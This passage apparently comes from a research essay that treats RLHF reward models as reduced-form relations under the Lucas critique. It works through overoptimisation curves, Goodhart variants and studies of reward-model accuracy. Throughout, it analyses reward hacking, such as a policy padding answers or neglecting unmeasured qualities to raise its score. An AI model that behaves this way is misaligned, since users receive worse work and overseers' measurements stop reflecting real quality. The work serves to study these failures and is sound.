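Econometrics textbooks define a reduced form as the result of solving a system of equations for its outcomes. It expresses each outcome in terms of variables determined outside the system and any random shocks. The sales equation Q = 40 − t is an example. Haile, who traces this definition back to at least 1950, notes that a reduced form can be used to answer some what-if questions, provided that the change being considered doesn't alter how outcomes depend on outside conditions.

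The phrase "reduced form" is now used much more widely. Heckman describes how economists became disillusioned with structural models in the 1970s and 1980s, after seeing how much the estimates depended on assumptions. Many turned to measuring the effects of programmes with experiments, or the closest substitute they could find, and often left the economics implicit. "Reduced form" became a label for this work, and more loosely for any empirical work without an explicit model of behaviour. Haile thinks most current uses are wrong or incoherent. His least charitable definition is an equation that its author refuses to derive or justify but still treats as causal when drawing conclusions.

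From here on, "reduced-form relation" means a fitted summary of past movements, like Hacche's equation for money. This is broader than the textbook definition. For example, it includes the line that predicts sales from price, which the textbook definition excludes because price is itself an outcome of the market.

On this usage, a relation can be both reduced-form and structural. Someone who knew nothing about supply and demand could fit Q = 40 − t to past taxes and sales, and the resulting reduced-form equation would also be structural for further changes in the tax. Being reduced-form therefore does not by itself show that a relation will fail.

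### How much structure a question needs

A finance ministry can work out how much revenue a tax of 10 would raise without a full structural model of buyers and sellers. The sales equation, 40 − t, gives 30 units and revenue of 300. Sales fall by 1 unit for each unit of tax, a rate that depends on the slopes of both demand and supply, but different pairs of slopes can produce it. For example, demand of 130 − 3P and supply of 1.5S − 5 would also give sales of 40 − t.

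Heckman calls the lesson he draws from a 1953 paper by Jacob Marschak "Marschak's Maxim". Economists can answer many questions about government policy with only a combination of structural parameters, which is often easier to identify than each parameter separately. They should therefore make only the assumptions needed to solve a well-posed problem.

Knowing only how sales respond to a tax may not be enough to predict the effect of a different policy. Suppose the government in the example caps the price at 25 and charges no tax. In the original market, buyers would want 50 units and sellers would offer 30, a shortage of 20. In the alternative market, the shortage would be 22.5. Sales respond to every tax in the same way in both markets, so no amount of data on taxes and sales alone can show which shortage to expect. Data on prices could, because a tax of 1 raises the buyers' price by 1/2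 in the original market and by 1/3 in the alternative one.

The maxim also doesn't remove the need for theory when a government policy is new. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2008) separates three tasks: evaluating a policy that has already been in force, applying the result to another setting, and forecasting the effect of a policy that has never been tried. If the good has never been taxed, there are no past taxes to compare. But if a tax of 1 affects sellers in the same way as a rise of 1 in their costs, we can use past changes in costs to forecast the effect of the tax. The forecast depends on this assumption about how sellers behave.

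### Testing for invariance

Economists can sometimes check whether a relation was invariant to changes that have already happened. One way is to test for super exogeneity, a term Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard used in a 1983 article. Their earlier working paper, *Exogeneity* (1979), defines exogeneity relative to a purpose. A variable x is exogenous for that purpose if economists can analyse the data taking x as given, without losing relevant information. Super exogeneity also requires the parameters of interest in the relation between y and x to stay the same when the process that generates x changes.

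To test this, an economist fits one model of y given x and another of how x behaves. The economist then finds the dates when the second model shifted, perhaps because the government adopted a new rule. If the first model shifted at the same dates, the relation was not invariant.

In the market with random shifts, the price fails this test. When the government steadies supply, the price becomes less variable and the slope of the line predicting sales goes from −1 to 0. If a regulator instead sets the price without regard to current demand and ensures that buyers can get all they want, the fitted slope will be −2, and it will remain −2 when the regulator switches to higher or more variable prices.

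*Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) uses a small model of Britain's demand for money, whose breakdown lay behind Goodhart's law, to illustrate what exogeneity and invariance imply for advice on government policy. The test can reveal a change in the relation only if x has actually shifted, and by enough. A pass is evidence only about shifts of the kind that occurred. A demand curve that has held through thirty changes in a permanent tax might not hold under the first temporary one.

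Economists can apply the definition to an intervention that nobody has tried by naming the intervention and asking what would stay fixed under it. That may be only part of a relation. New factories changed 40 − t to 50 − t, for example, but left the effect of each unit of tax unchanged. For a reward model, the most obvious intervention is training, in which answers from a new policy replace those that raters compared. Telling raters how developers will use their choices is a different intervention, and a reward model could hold under either one and fail under the other.

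## In what sense a reward model is a reduced-form relation

Training changes which answers a reward model has to score, so whether the model survives training depends on what its scores summarise. There is a simple argument that they summarise too little:

1. Developers fit the reward model to raters' choices between answers that the starting policy wrote.
2. The fit depends on which features occurred together in those answers. If the longer ones usually contained more careful work, the model gives credit for length.
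3. Training changes which features occur together, because it makes high-scoring features more common and some are easier to produce than others.
4. Therefore the fitted scores stop describing the answers that the new policy writes.

If this is right, a reward model is a reduced-form relation, and it fails for the reason Lucas gave.

Three earlier works make parts of this argument, but none applies it to a reward model fitted to raters' choices. The closest is *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), whose second author is the economist the law is named after. It quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who named the Lucas critique as one of three challenges for machine learning, and offers its own model as an example of how to meet it. But its subject is people who game a published scoring formula, such as one for consumer credit. The textbook *Patterns,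 predictions, and actions* (2021) also discusses the critique, and stresses that Lucas was not asking for more dynamic models. *XChoice* (2026) cites the critique as a reason to check whether AI systems weigh trade-offs as people do, and not only whether they make the same choices.

There is also a respectable case for calling reward models structural, although a model can have a structural form and still fail Hurwicz's test of staying the same under the intervention in question. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that structural work is distinctive because it infers people's preferences. They compare reduced-form work to imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do. By that standard, the starting policy is the reduced form, and the reward model is structural because it infers scores from choices using the same kind of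 formula as economists' models of choice.

### A policy that pads its answers

Suppose the quality of an answer, meaning how much good it does the user, equals the effort that went into it. Its length equals effort plus padding, which is text that does the user no good. In the starting policy's answers, effort and padding vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The reward model sees only length. The fitted slope of quality on length is their covariance divided by the variance of length:

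slope = Var(effort) / (Var(effort) + Var(padding)) = 1/2

A new policy adds 4 units of padding to every answer. The reward model predicts 2 units of extra quality, but users get none.

The formula is the same as for Lucas's consumer, with effort in place of permanent income, padding in place of transitory income and k equal to 1. As in the first reading of his example, only the behaviour of whoever produces the data has changed. Raters would judge any given answer as they did before.

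Refitting the model might not reveal the problem. If every answer has 4 extra units of padding, the slope among the new answers is still 0.5, and only the average quality at a given length has fallen. Comparisons between two of the new answers can't show this drop because the extra padding cancels out, so the reward model would predict raters' choices between them as accurately as before. The slope changes when the amount of padding varies more than it used to. With a padding variance of 9, the slope is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the old model overstates the value of an extra unit of length fivefold.

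Lucas explained how economic models that forecast well could still lead to bad advice, and developers face a similar problem with reward models. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls it "objective mismatch", because developers train reward models to classify preferences accurately, not to produce good policies. It describes a reward model's accuracy as a proxy for a proxy.

### Choosing long answers and adding words

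Suppose a developer samples many answers from the unchanged policy and keeps one that is 4 units longer than average. If effort and padding are both normally distributed, about half of the extra length is effort. Quality is therefore 2 units higher on average, as the reward model predicts. The fitted line is structural for choosing among the starting policy's answers, but not for adding padding to them.

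Training could resemble either. The training objective, the average score minus τ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two answers to the same question with the same score therefore keep their relative odds, so the average quality of answers to a question at any given score does not change. In the padding example with τ = 0.25, the best policy raises effort and padding by 2 units each, which raises length by 4 and quality by 2, as predicted.

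This is a problem for the argument, because perfect training on the usual objective would be a form of selection that leaves the relation between score and quality intact for each question. Training could still go wrong by reaching scores that hardly any rated answers had, where quality might be low, but that would be a failure to learn what such answers are like rather than a change in the relation.

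Real training adjusts a network in many small steps rather than weighing up every possible answer, and the network may learn to pad its answers long before it learns to take more care. Answers with a given score would then contain more padding and less effort than before, as the argument requires.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) offers some evidence on whether fitted values hold during training. It starts several training runs from a common branch point and tracks a quantity called rent. At the branch point, it estimates how much rent goes with each of five features of answers, then uses these fixed estimates to value later changes in the features. The results matched the observed ranking of the runs early in training, but not late. Runs that had moved further from the branch point also tended to show larger rises in rent and larger falls in the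 gold reward, the study's stand-in for true reward. For both quantities, the rank correlation with distance was about 0.9 in magnitude in one batch and 0.8 in another. Shifting coefficients would produce this pattern, but fixed, curved relations could produce a similar one, and the analysis was exploratory.

### Would a better reward model escape?

A real reward model takes the whole answer as input, not just its length, so it can in principle distinguish padding from effort. With enough flexibility, and comparisons that cover every kind of answer, it should learn how raters judge each text. If raters don't know or care which policy wrote a text, they judge it the same way under every policy, and the reward model would be a fixed function of the text. Any failure would then come from extrapolation, which more data could fix. Lucas made the stronger claim that even perfect knowledge of θ under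 the old government policy would not be enough to predict the effects of a new one.

Much of this objection is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes two faults in learned rewards. A reward model may extrapolate badly, giving high scores to poor answers outside the range of its data, or it may have learned a spurious correlation. The second fault often results from a shortage of the right data too, since enough examples of long, careless answers would teach the model not to reward length.

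Such data may be hard to get from the starting policy. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so the support is formally complete. But if the policy produces a certain kind of answer once in a million tries, 100,000 comparisons will probably include no examples of it, even though training can make that kind of answer common.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if the Bradley-Terry formula can't reproduce raters' preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which policy wrote the answers. This is true even with unlimited data, and even when two policies write the same answers in different proportions.

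The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores give, for each answer, the correct average probability of beating another answer drawn from the policy. They can still give the wrong probability for a particular pair, A and B. If they do, and a new policy produces B more often, B counts for more in A's average, so the old scores no longer give the correct average and the fit has to change.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3, but the data contain only the first two comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 2/3 corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, so A scores ln 2 more than B, and B scores ln 2 more than C. A therefore scores ln 4 more than C, and the model predicts that raters will choose A over C with probability 4/5, when the true probability is 1/3.

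The problem remains when every pair appears in the data, so a defender of the objection can't blame the missing comparison alone. Suppose the policy writes B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, and the developers draw both answers in each pair from the policy. With unlimited data, the best fit gives A a 76% chance of beating C. If the policy writes all three equally often, the best fit gives 50%. If it writes A 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, the best fit gives 36%, which is close to the truth.

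Now suppose the developers train on these scores. The starting policy mostly writes B, so A gets the highest score and training makes A common. When the developers refit the reward model to the new answers, C gets the highest score. After another round of training and refitting, B does. The ranking keeps changing even though the raters' tastes stay the same. This is a close counterpart to Lucas's shifting θ, except that it doesn't involve anyone's expectations.

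Munos and colleagues show that three people can produce the same cycle even if each ranks the answers consistently. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, so two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula can fail even without a cycle. If raters also preferred A to C with probability 2/3, the overall ranking would be consistent, but the formula requires 4/5.

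Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one a rater will prefer, without scoring either one separately. They describe it as essentially invariant to the policy that supplied the data. It still needs data on the relevant pairs and raters who don't change.

The theorem does not give the size of the shift. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits almost perfectly, the policy will hardly matter. So the objection defeats the simple argument but not a narrower version of it. A reward model depends on the policy behind its data to the extent that it compresses what it summarises, whether by reducing a text to a few features or by reducing the views of people who disagree to one number.

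### Who plays the government?

In Lucas's argument, a government changes its policy and people respond. There are at least three ways to assign these roles in RLHF, and they explain different failures.

In the padding example, the trained policy plays the government's role, exploiting a fitted relation between length and quality by raising length directly. Nobody else has to respond, so the example is closer to Haavelmo's model of banks than to Lucas's consumer. The starting policy's habits produced the link between length and effort, much as the banks' usual practice produced the link between interest rates and prices. This version of the argument explains why a reward model can fail before any user has seen the new answers. But it offers no general way to predict how the relation will change, because nobody in it has preferences or expectations from which to calculate a response.

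#### The designer as the government

In the second version, the designer corresponds to the government, the reward model to a tax schedule, and the AI system to the people who respond to incentives. A designer who predicts the effect of a new reward from the system's behaviour under the old one makes the mistake Lucas described.

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician fits a formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it, and people then alter their characteristics to improve their predicted outcome. If the cost of altering a characteristic by an amount a is (c/2)·a², each person alters it by the formula's slope divided by c. With a slope of 0.5 and c = 0.125, everyone adds 4 units and the predictions are too high by 2, as in the padding example. A statistician who knows the cost can work this out in advance and lower the formula's constant term by 2. If the cost instead depends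 on the percentage change, people with larger true values make larger alterations, and the statistician has to reduce the slope.

This is a structural remedy in Lucas's sense, since it takes people's aims and costs as given and recalculates their behaviour. Under the first kind of cost, though, it corrects only the predictions. People still have the same reason to alter their characteristics, and Hennessy and Goodhart note that they keep doing so although they gain nothing. That may be good enough for a lender who wants accurate forecasts, but it is useless for training an assistant, because subtracting 2 from every score leaves the policy with the same incentive to pad.

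*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a different economic model, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's actual goal.

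In a simple example, a designer values two qualities, polish and accuracy, equally. Each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 100 units of effort. Spending 50 units on each gives the highest total value, 14.1. If the evaluation rewards polish at its true weight of 1 but does not reward accuracy, then with λ = 0.5 the system acts as though polish had a weight of 1 and accuracy 0.5. It spends 80 units on polish and 20 on accuracy, and the total value falls to 13.4. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99 on polish and 1 on accuracy, and the total value is 10.9.

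Wang and Huang define a "distortion index" for each quality as the ratio of the system's weight to the designer's weight. They suggest computing it before release to find which qualities a system is likely to neglect. The index ranks qualities usefully, but one of their rules for reading it is wrong. They state that a rewarded quality will get too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight, but this depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. In the example with λ = 0.5, polish still gets 76 units when its reward weight is cut to 0.8, well above the ideal 50.

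They also conclude that reward hacking is an unavoidable equilibrium under any finite evaluation, but the mathematics supports this only if the evaluation leaves some qualities out altogether. A single overall score can prevent reward hacking if it weights the qualities correctly, although Wang and Huang argue that it can't because it provides just one dimension of feedback. For example, a score that gave polish and accuracy equal weight would lead the system to the ideal division between them.

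Their argument about AI agents is more persuasive. An agent with more tools can combine them in more ways, and each combination may need its own check. If half of all pairs of tools interact, their formula gives at least 33 qualities to check for 10 tools and 430 for 40. A team that can check three qualities per tool would cover about 92% of them with 10 tools and 28% with 40. These percentages are only a rough guide to the harm, because some of the unchecked combinations may hardly matter.

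This version explains why a new hack often appears after one is fixed, as effort moves to whatever still earns reward. It also covers automatic checks, which involve no raters. The "response" is the result of training, and Wang and Huang require only that the system behave as if it were maximising something.

#### Raters and users as the people who respond

In the third version, human raters and users play the part of the people in Lucas's argument. Raters may learn to distrust a feature that has become automatic, and users may ask different questions once they know what an assistant does well. This version is closest to Lucas's original argument because people can form expectations about the policy and act on them. It is also the only version in which a reward model's score for a text can be correct at first and later become wrong.

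*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys machine learning work on predictions that influence what they predict, a problem that *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats as central to the Lucas critique. Suppose an assistant adds caveats more often when a model predicts that more users like them, and users tire of caveats as they see more. If the model predicts that a share p of users like caveats, let the actual share be 0.9 − 0.5p. When the model predicts 90%, only 45% of users end up liking caveats, but a prediction of 60% comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent prediction exists whenever the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps.

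A prediction can come true without benefiting anyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can reduce its prediction errors by learning what people want, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A reward model could get better at predicting users' choices in either way, and its accuracy alone would not show which.

### Failures in which no relation changes

Scores can also fail while every relation stays fixed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways scores fail into four types. It mentions the Lucas critique as closely related but doesn't assign it to a type. Sorting the types by whether the relation between score and goal changes shows how many of these failures the critique covers.

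| Type | What happens | Does the relation change? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses favourable errors | No |
| Extremal | High scores lead to unfamiliar cases, where the fit is poor or another relation applies | No, it was always different there |
| Causal | An action changes the score without changing the goal to match | Yes |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims responds to the score | Often, but sometimes they only select harder |

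Padding belongs to Manheim and Garrabrant's causal type. Their example is a model of wind speeds used to decide where to build windmills. The model can be entirely correct and still fail, because the windmills slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant contrast this type with the first two, which need only selection.

Regressional failure is also known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose a reward model's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed with a variance of 1. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers, its score will be about 2.5 units too high on average, because the developer has picked the answer with the largest positive error. If the answers instead differ in quality, also with a variance of 1, the winner scores about 3.5 above average but is only about 1.8 better. The winner disappoints even though nobody's behaviour and no relation has changed.

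In that example the true reward still rises, so it is not overoptimisation in the strict sense. A different pattern of errors can make the true reward fall. Suppose the scores are correct, except that one answer in 1,000 gets an enormous bonus of random size, unrelated to its quality. The best-scoring of 100 answers usually has no bonus, and it is about 2.3 units better than average. The best-scoring of 10,000 almost certainly has one, so on average it is no better than an answer picked at random. Selecting from more answers has raised the score and eliminated the gain in quality, although the reward model would have given each answer the same score throughout. The Lucas critique therefore can't account for all overoptimisation.

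Scarcity can have a similar effect. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines that we care about the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y) but measure only happiness. Resources limit us to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. If we start with 3 units of each, maximising happiness leaves us with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25, although the limit and the value of each thing have not changed. If we start with 2 units of each, the same procedure raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. So whether optimising an incomplete measure does harm depends partly on how good things were to begin with.

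The kind of failure a developer faces matters because averaging several reward models reduces independent errors but not errors the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats the true reward and the learned one as two fixed functions, and finds that the effect of the difference between them grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. It also explains theoretically why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking. Averaging four models whose errors are independent and have the same variance cuts that variance to a quarter. But if all four learned from the same answers to associate length with quality, their average will reward padding as much as any one of them does. The LessWrong post *on the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that many classic cases are of this second sort, in which the error is not independent noise and the score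 tracked the goal only within the original range of data.

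## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Researchers need to know the true reward to see a policy overoptimise, and paying people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive. Most of the experiments below therefore replace the raters with a computer program and treat its output as the true reward. That output corresponds to a rater's label rather than to the user's welfare. The program's criteria never change, so any failure has to come from the reward model or the policy.

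### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for this research in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, as in RLHF. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the unchanged policy writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

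With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

where α governs the initial rise and β the later fall. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. For this method, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert d into a number of answers:

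| Answers sampled per question | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

These coefficients are only illustrative, but the shape of the curve, which Gao and colleagues chose using data on up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at about d = 20. Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, so the same d does not represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

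Best-of-n sampling only selects among the starting policy's answers, so the average quality of answers to a question at any given proxy score doesn't change. The gold score can fall only if the starting policy's answers with the highest proxy scores were already worse than those with fairly high ones, so the Lucas critique doesn't explain the best-of-n half of the results.

The remaining explanations are noise and extrapolation. Ordinary noise, as in the optimiser's curse, can explain why a policy's score is too high, but not why the policy gets worse with more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to extrapolation, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Rare but very large errors could also cause a decline, and the experiment does not rule them out.

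Reinforcement learning can change the relation between proxy and gold scores more than best-of-n sampling can. At a given proxy score, its answers initially had lower gold scores than best-of-n answers, but they later reached a higher peak. If training had only reweighted the starting policy's answers, the two methods' curves should have been close, though not identical. Part of the difference may arise because training changed the gold score associated with a given proxy score. If so, training did not always lower that gold score.

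Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The true reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature responsible.

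Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. Suppose σ and p are both 1 and K is large. With 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9. With a million, it is 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further movement away from the starting policy can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

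A scaling law of this form, with the gain growing as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Yet the theory behind it doesn't involve a changed relation. Every answer has a fixed reward, and the developer runs out of information about which answer is best. But both optimisation methods that Aouad and colleagues tested select from the starting policy's answers, so the good fit doesn't show what happens when training changes the mix of answers at a given score.

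*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically how optimising a proxy can make the true reward rise and then fall, even without noise or unfamiliar cases. Suppose a policy's polish and accuracy can add up to at most 2. The true reward is polish plus twice accuracy, but the proxy is twice polish plus accuracy. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of polish for each unit of accuracy. Both rewards rise until the policy reaches the limit, with 1.33 units of polish, 0.67 of accuracy and a true reward of 2.67. After that, the proxy can rise only if the policy trades accuracy for polish, so the policy ends with 2 units of polish, no accuracy and a true reward of 2. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same rise and fall, so the curve is weak evidence about its cause.

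### A reward that works for only one policy

Training another policy on a learned reward tests more directly whether the reward depends on the policy behind its data. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot whose true reward is a known formula. They first trained a policy and a reward model together. The policy produced short stretches of behaviour, a program compared them using the true reward, and the reward model learned from the comparisons while the policy trained on the reward model's scores. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

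McKinney and colleagues varied the first policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. They ran the procedure ten times at each setting and trained five new policies per run.

The reward model from the longest training runs had learned almost entirely from examples of good running. Its training data included little of the clumsy movement that a new policy starts with, or of the stages between clumsy and competent movement. The first policy didn't need guidance on those stages late in training, because the reward model kept receiving fresh comparisons of whatever that policy was doing. The forecasters Lucas described were in a similar position, because they kept refitting their equations.

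The likely mechanism is extrapolation, although the result looks like the policy dependence the critique predicts. The true reward was a fixed formula throughout, and McKinney and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of the data. A toy experiment supports this explanation. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the data contained little about the other room, and a single reward model sometimes gave very high scores there by accident. Some new policies trained on that model did better than the original policy, but almost as many earned almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Longer training between comparisons did not noticeably worsen the failures in this toy task, so the running robot result may not carry over to other tasks.

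### Accurate reward models and poor policies

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it picks the right answer. Several studies have tested whether accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. They treated each model as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the attainable improvement a policy achieved when trained on the proxy instead of the truth. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Proxies with similar accuracy could still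 lead to very different policies.

Testing accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve the predictions of quality. The correlation rose slightly for reinforcement learning, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n sampling, from 0.75 to 0.64. If scores depended heavily on the policy, the predictions should have improved, although the answers tested came from the policy before training. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted quality better when the preferred answers in the test were among the very best. This fits the extrapolation explanation, because training moves the policy towards such answers.

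Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a sharper contrast between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They scored 113 reward models on a new accuracy benchmark, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers to questions on maths, coding and other subjects. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They also tested 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. The benchmark could identify very poor ones, but models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly, apparently because developers had built them from a different base model than the policy's.

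This resembles the difference between choosing long answers and adding words. An accurate reward model is good for scoring answers from an unchanged policy, but less reliable for training a new one. The weak correlation may also have causes other than a changed relation. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide any drop in quality late in training. The 17 reward models may also have been too similar for a strong correlation to appear.

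*R-Align* (2026) compared two AI judges with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training the same starting policy in the same experimental setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed. The comparison covers only two judges and doesn't show whether the worse one extrapolated badly or rewarded a feature whose meaning changed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also found that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of trained policies, and recommends testing reward models on answers from many different models.

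Even very low error on the starting policy's answers can't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the starting policy writes a terrible answer once in a million tries. Its true value is −10, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. Every other answer has a true value of 0 and a score of 0. The average squared error is only 0.0004, and a test of ordinary size would probably miss the bad answer. With τ = 0.5, the best policy under the usual training objective gives the bad answer 99.8% of the time. With τ = 1, it does so only about 2% of the time. If scores and true values are bounded, a small enough error does limit the harm for a given τ. But for any nonzero error, however small, a weak enough penalty can lead the policy to give the wrongly scored answer most of the time.

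Lucas's consumption equation failed in a similar way, because the old data included no permanent supplement. But developers could discover the terrible answer's true value without changing the policy, by deliberately seeking it out and collecting more comparisons, whereas old income data can't show how consumers will respond to a new rule. Lucas also said that short-term forecasting records could contain no information about the long-run effects of a government policy. The experiments support a milder conclusion, since correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 provide considerable information.

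Accuracy can also fail to predict quality when every ranking is right. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a policy's usual answers score 0.500 and 0.501, the reward model may rank them correctly, but the gap is too small for the policy to improve quickly. They also prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

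The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly identical scores to another's. So the best reward model can depend on the policy even if no score is wrong, which is another possible explanation for Malik and colleagues' results. Similar scores can't by themselves explain the collapse in *R-Align*, though. They slow down learning, but the policy in *R-Align* got worse while its reward was rising.

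### Forecasting how a policy will respond

If training regularly disrupts fitted relations, we might expect it to be hard to forecast what a policy will do when its reward changes. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a study from November 2026, shows that some responses are quite predictable. Its authors made eight edited reward models that gave more or less credit for four features of an answer: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. A ninth reward model served as a placebo. They trained six partly trained policies on each of the nine, in 54 runs of 200 steps, and fixed their forecasts before the first run. The forecast for each feature was

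change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in score)

where Cov is the covariance across the current policy's answers to the same question, and κ is a number that sets the scale. To forecast whether answers will get longer, for example, a developer samples some answers from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. If the longer ones gain more from the edit than the shorter ones, the policy should start writing longer answers.

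Two of the eight edits made length run out of control, and the researchers excluded them under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, 20 forecasts had the same direction for all six policies, and all 20 were right. The covariance method explained 82% of the size of the changes in formatting and length. An alternative based on how much the score drops when someone deletes each feature explained only 50%. The gap came mostly from length, which nobody can delete without deleting something else. The covariance method also explained 66% of the response to three ordinary upgrades to the reward model, using values of κ from the earlier runs.

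These results are consistent with Lucas's argument. He objected to assuming that people would not respond to a change in government policy, but he had no objection to predicting their response. If the designer is in the government's position, the forecast follows Lucas's advice, because it treats the policy as pursuing its reward and predicts what the policy will do when the reward changes. The results do count against a looser version of the critique, which holds that nothing measured before training is useful afterwards.

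However, predicting an answer's features is easier than predicting its quality. Rent is the proxy score minus a gold score, which in this study is the average from two stronger reward models. Between steps 20 and 30 of training, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on rent almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, although the forecasts of formatting and length still held. A short trial would have been just as misleading, because the actual ranking at step 25 was also close to the reverse of the ranking at step 200, although the three ordinary upgrades kept their order.

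The researchers also measured the covariance again after more training. In runs where the edit had reduced the credit for formatting, the incentive had grown to about twice its original value under a strong KL penalty and had changed sign under a weaker one. All the reward models were fixed, so the change came from the mix of answers the policy was writing. This measured change is fairly close to Lucas's shifting θ. It is less clear whether it caused the late reversal in quality. In a follow-up test, policies again moved further after a cut in credit than after an equal rise, but the gold score did not fall with the extra distance. The experiments also used only one small policy, with 1.7 billion parameters.

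### Passing the tests and being correct

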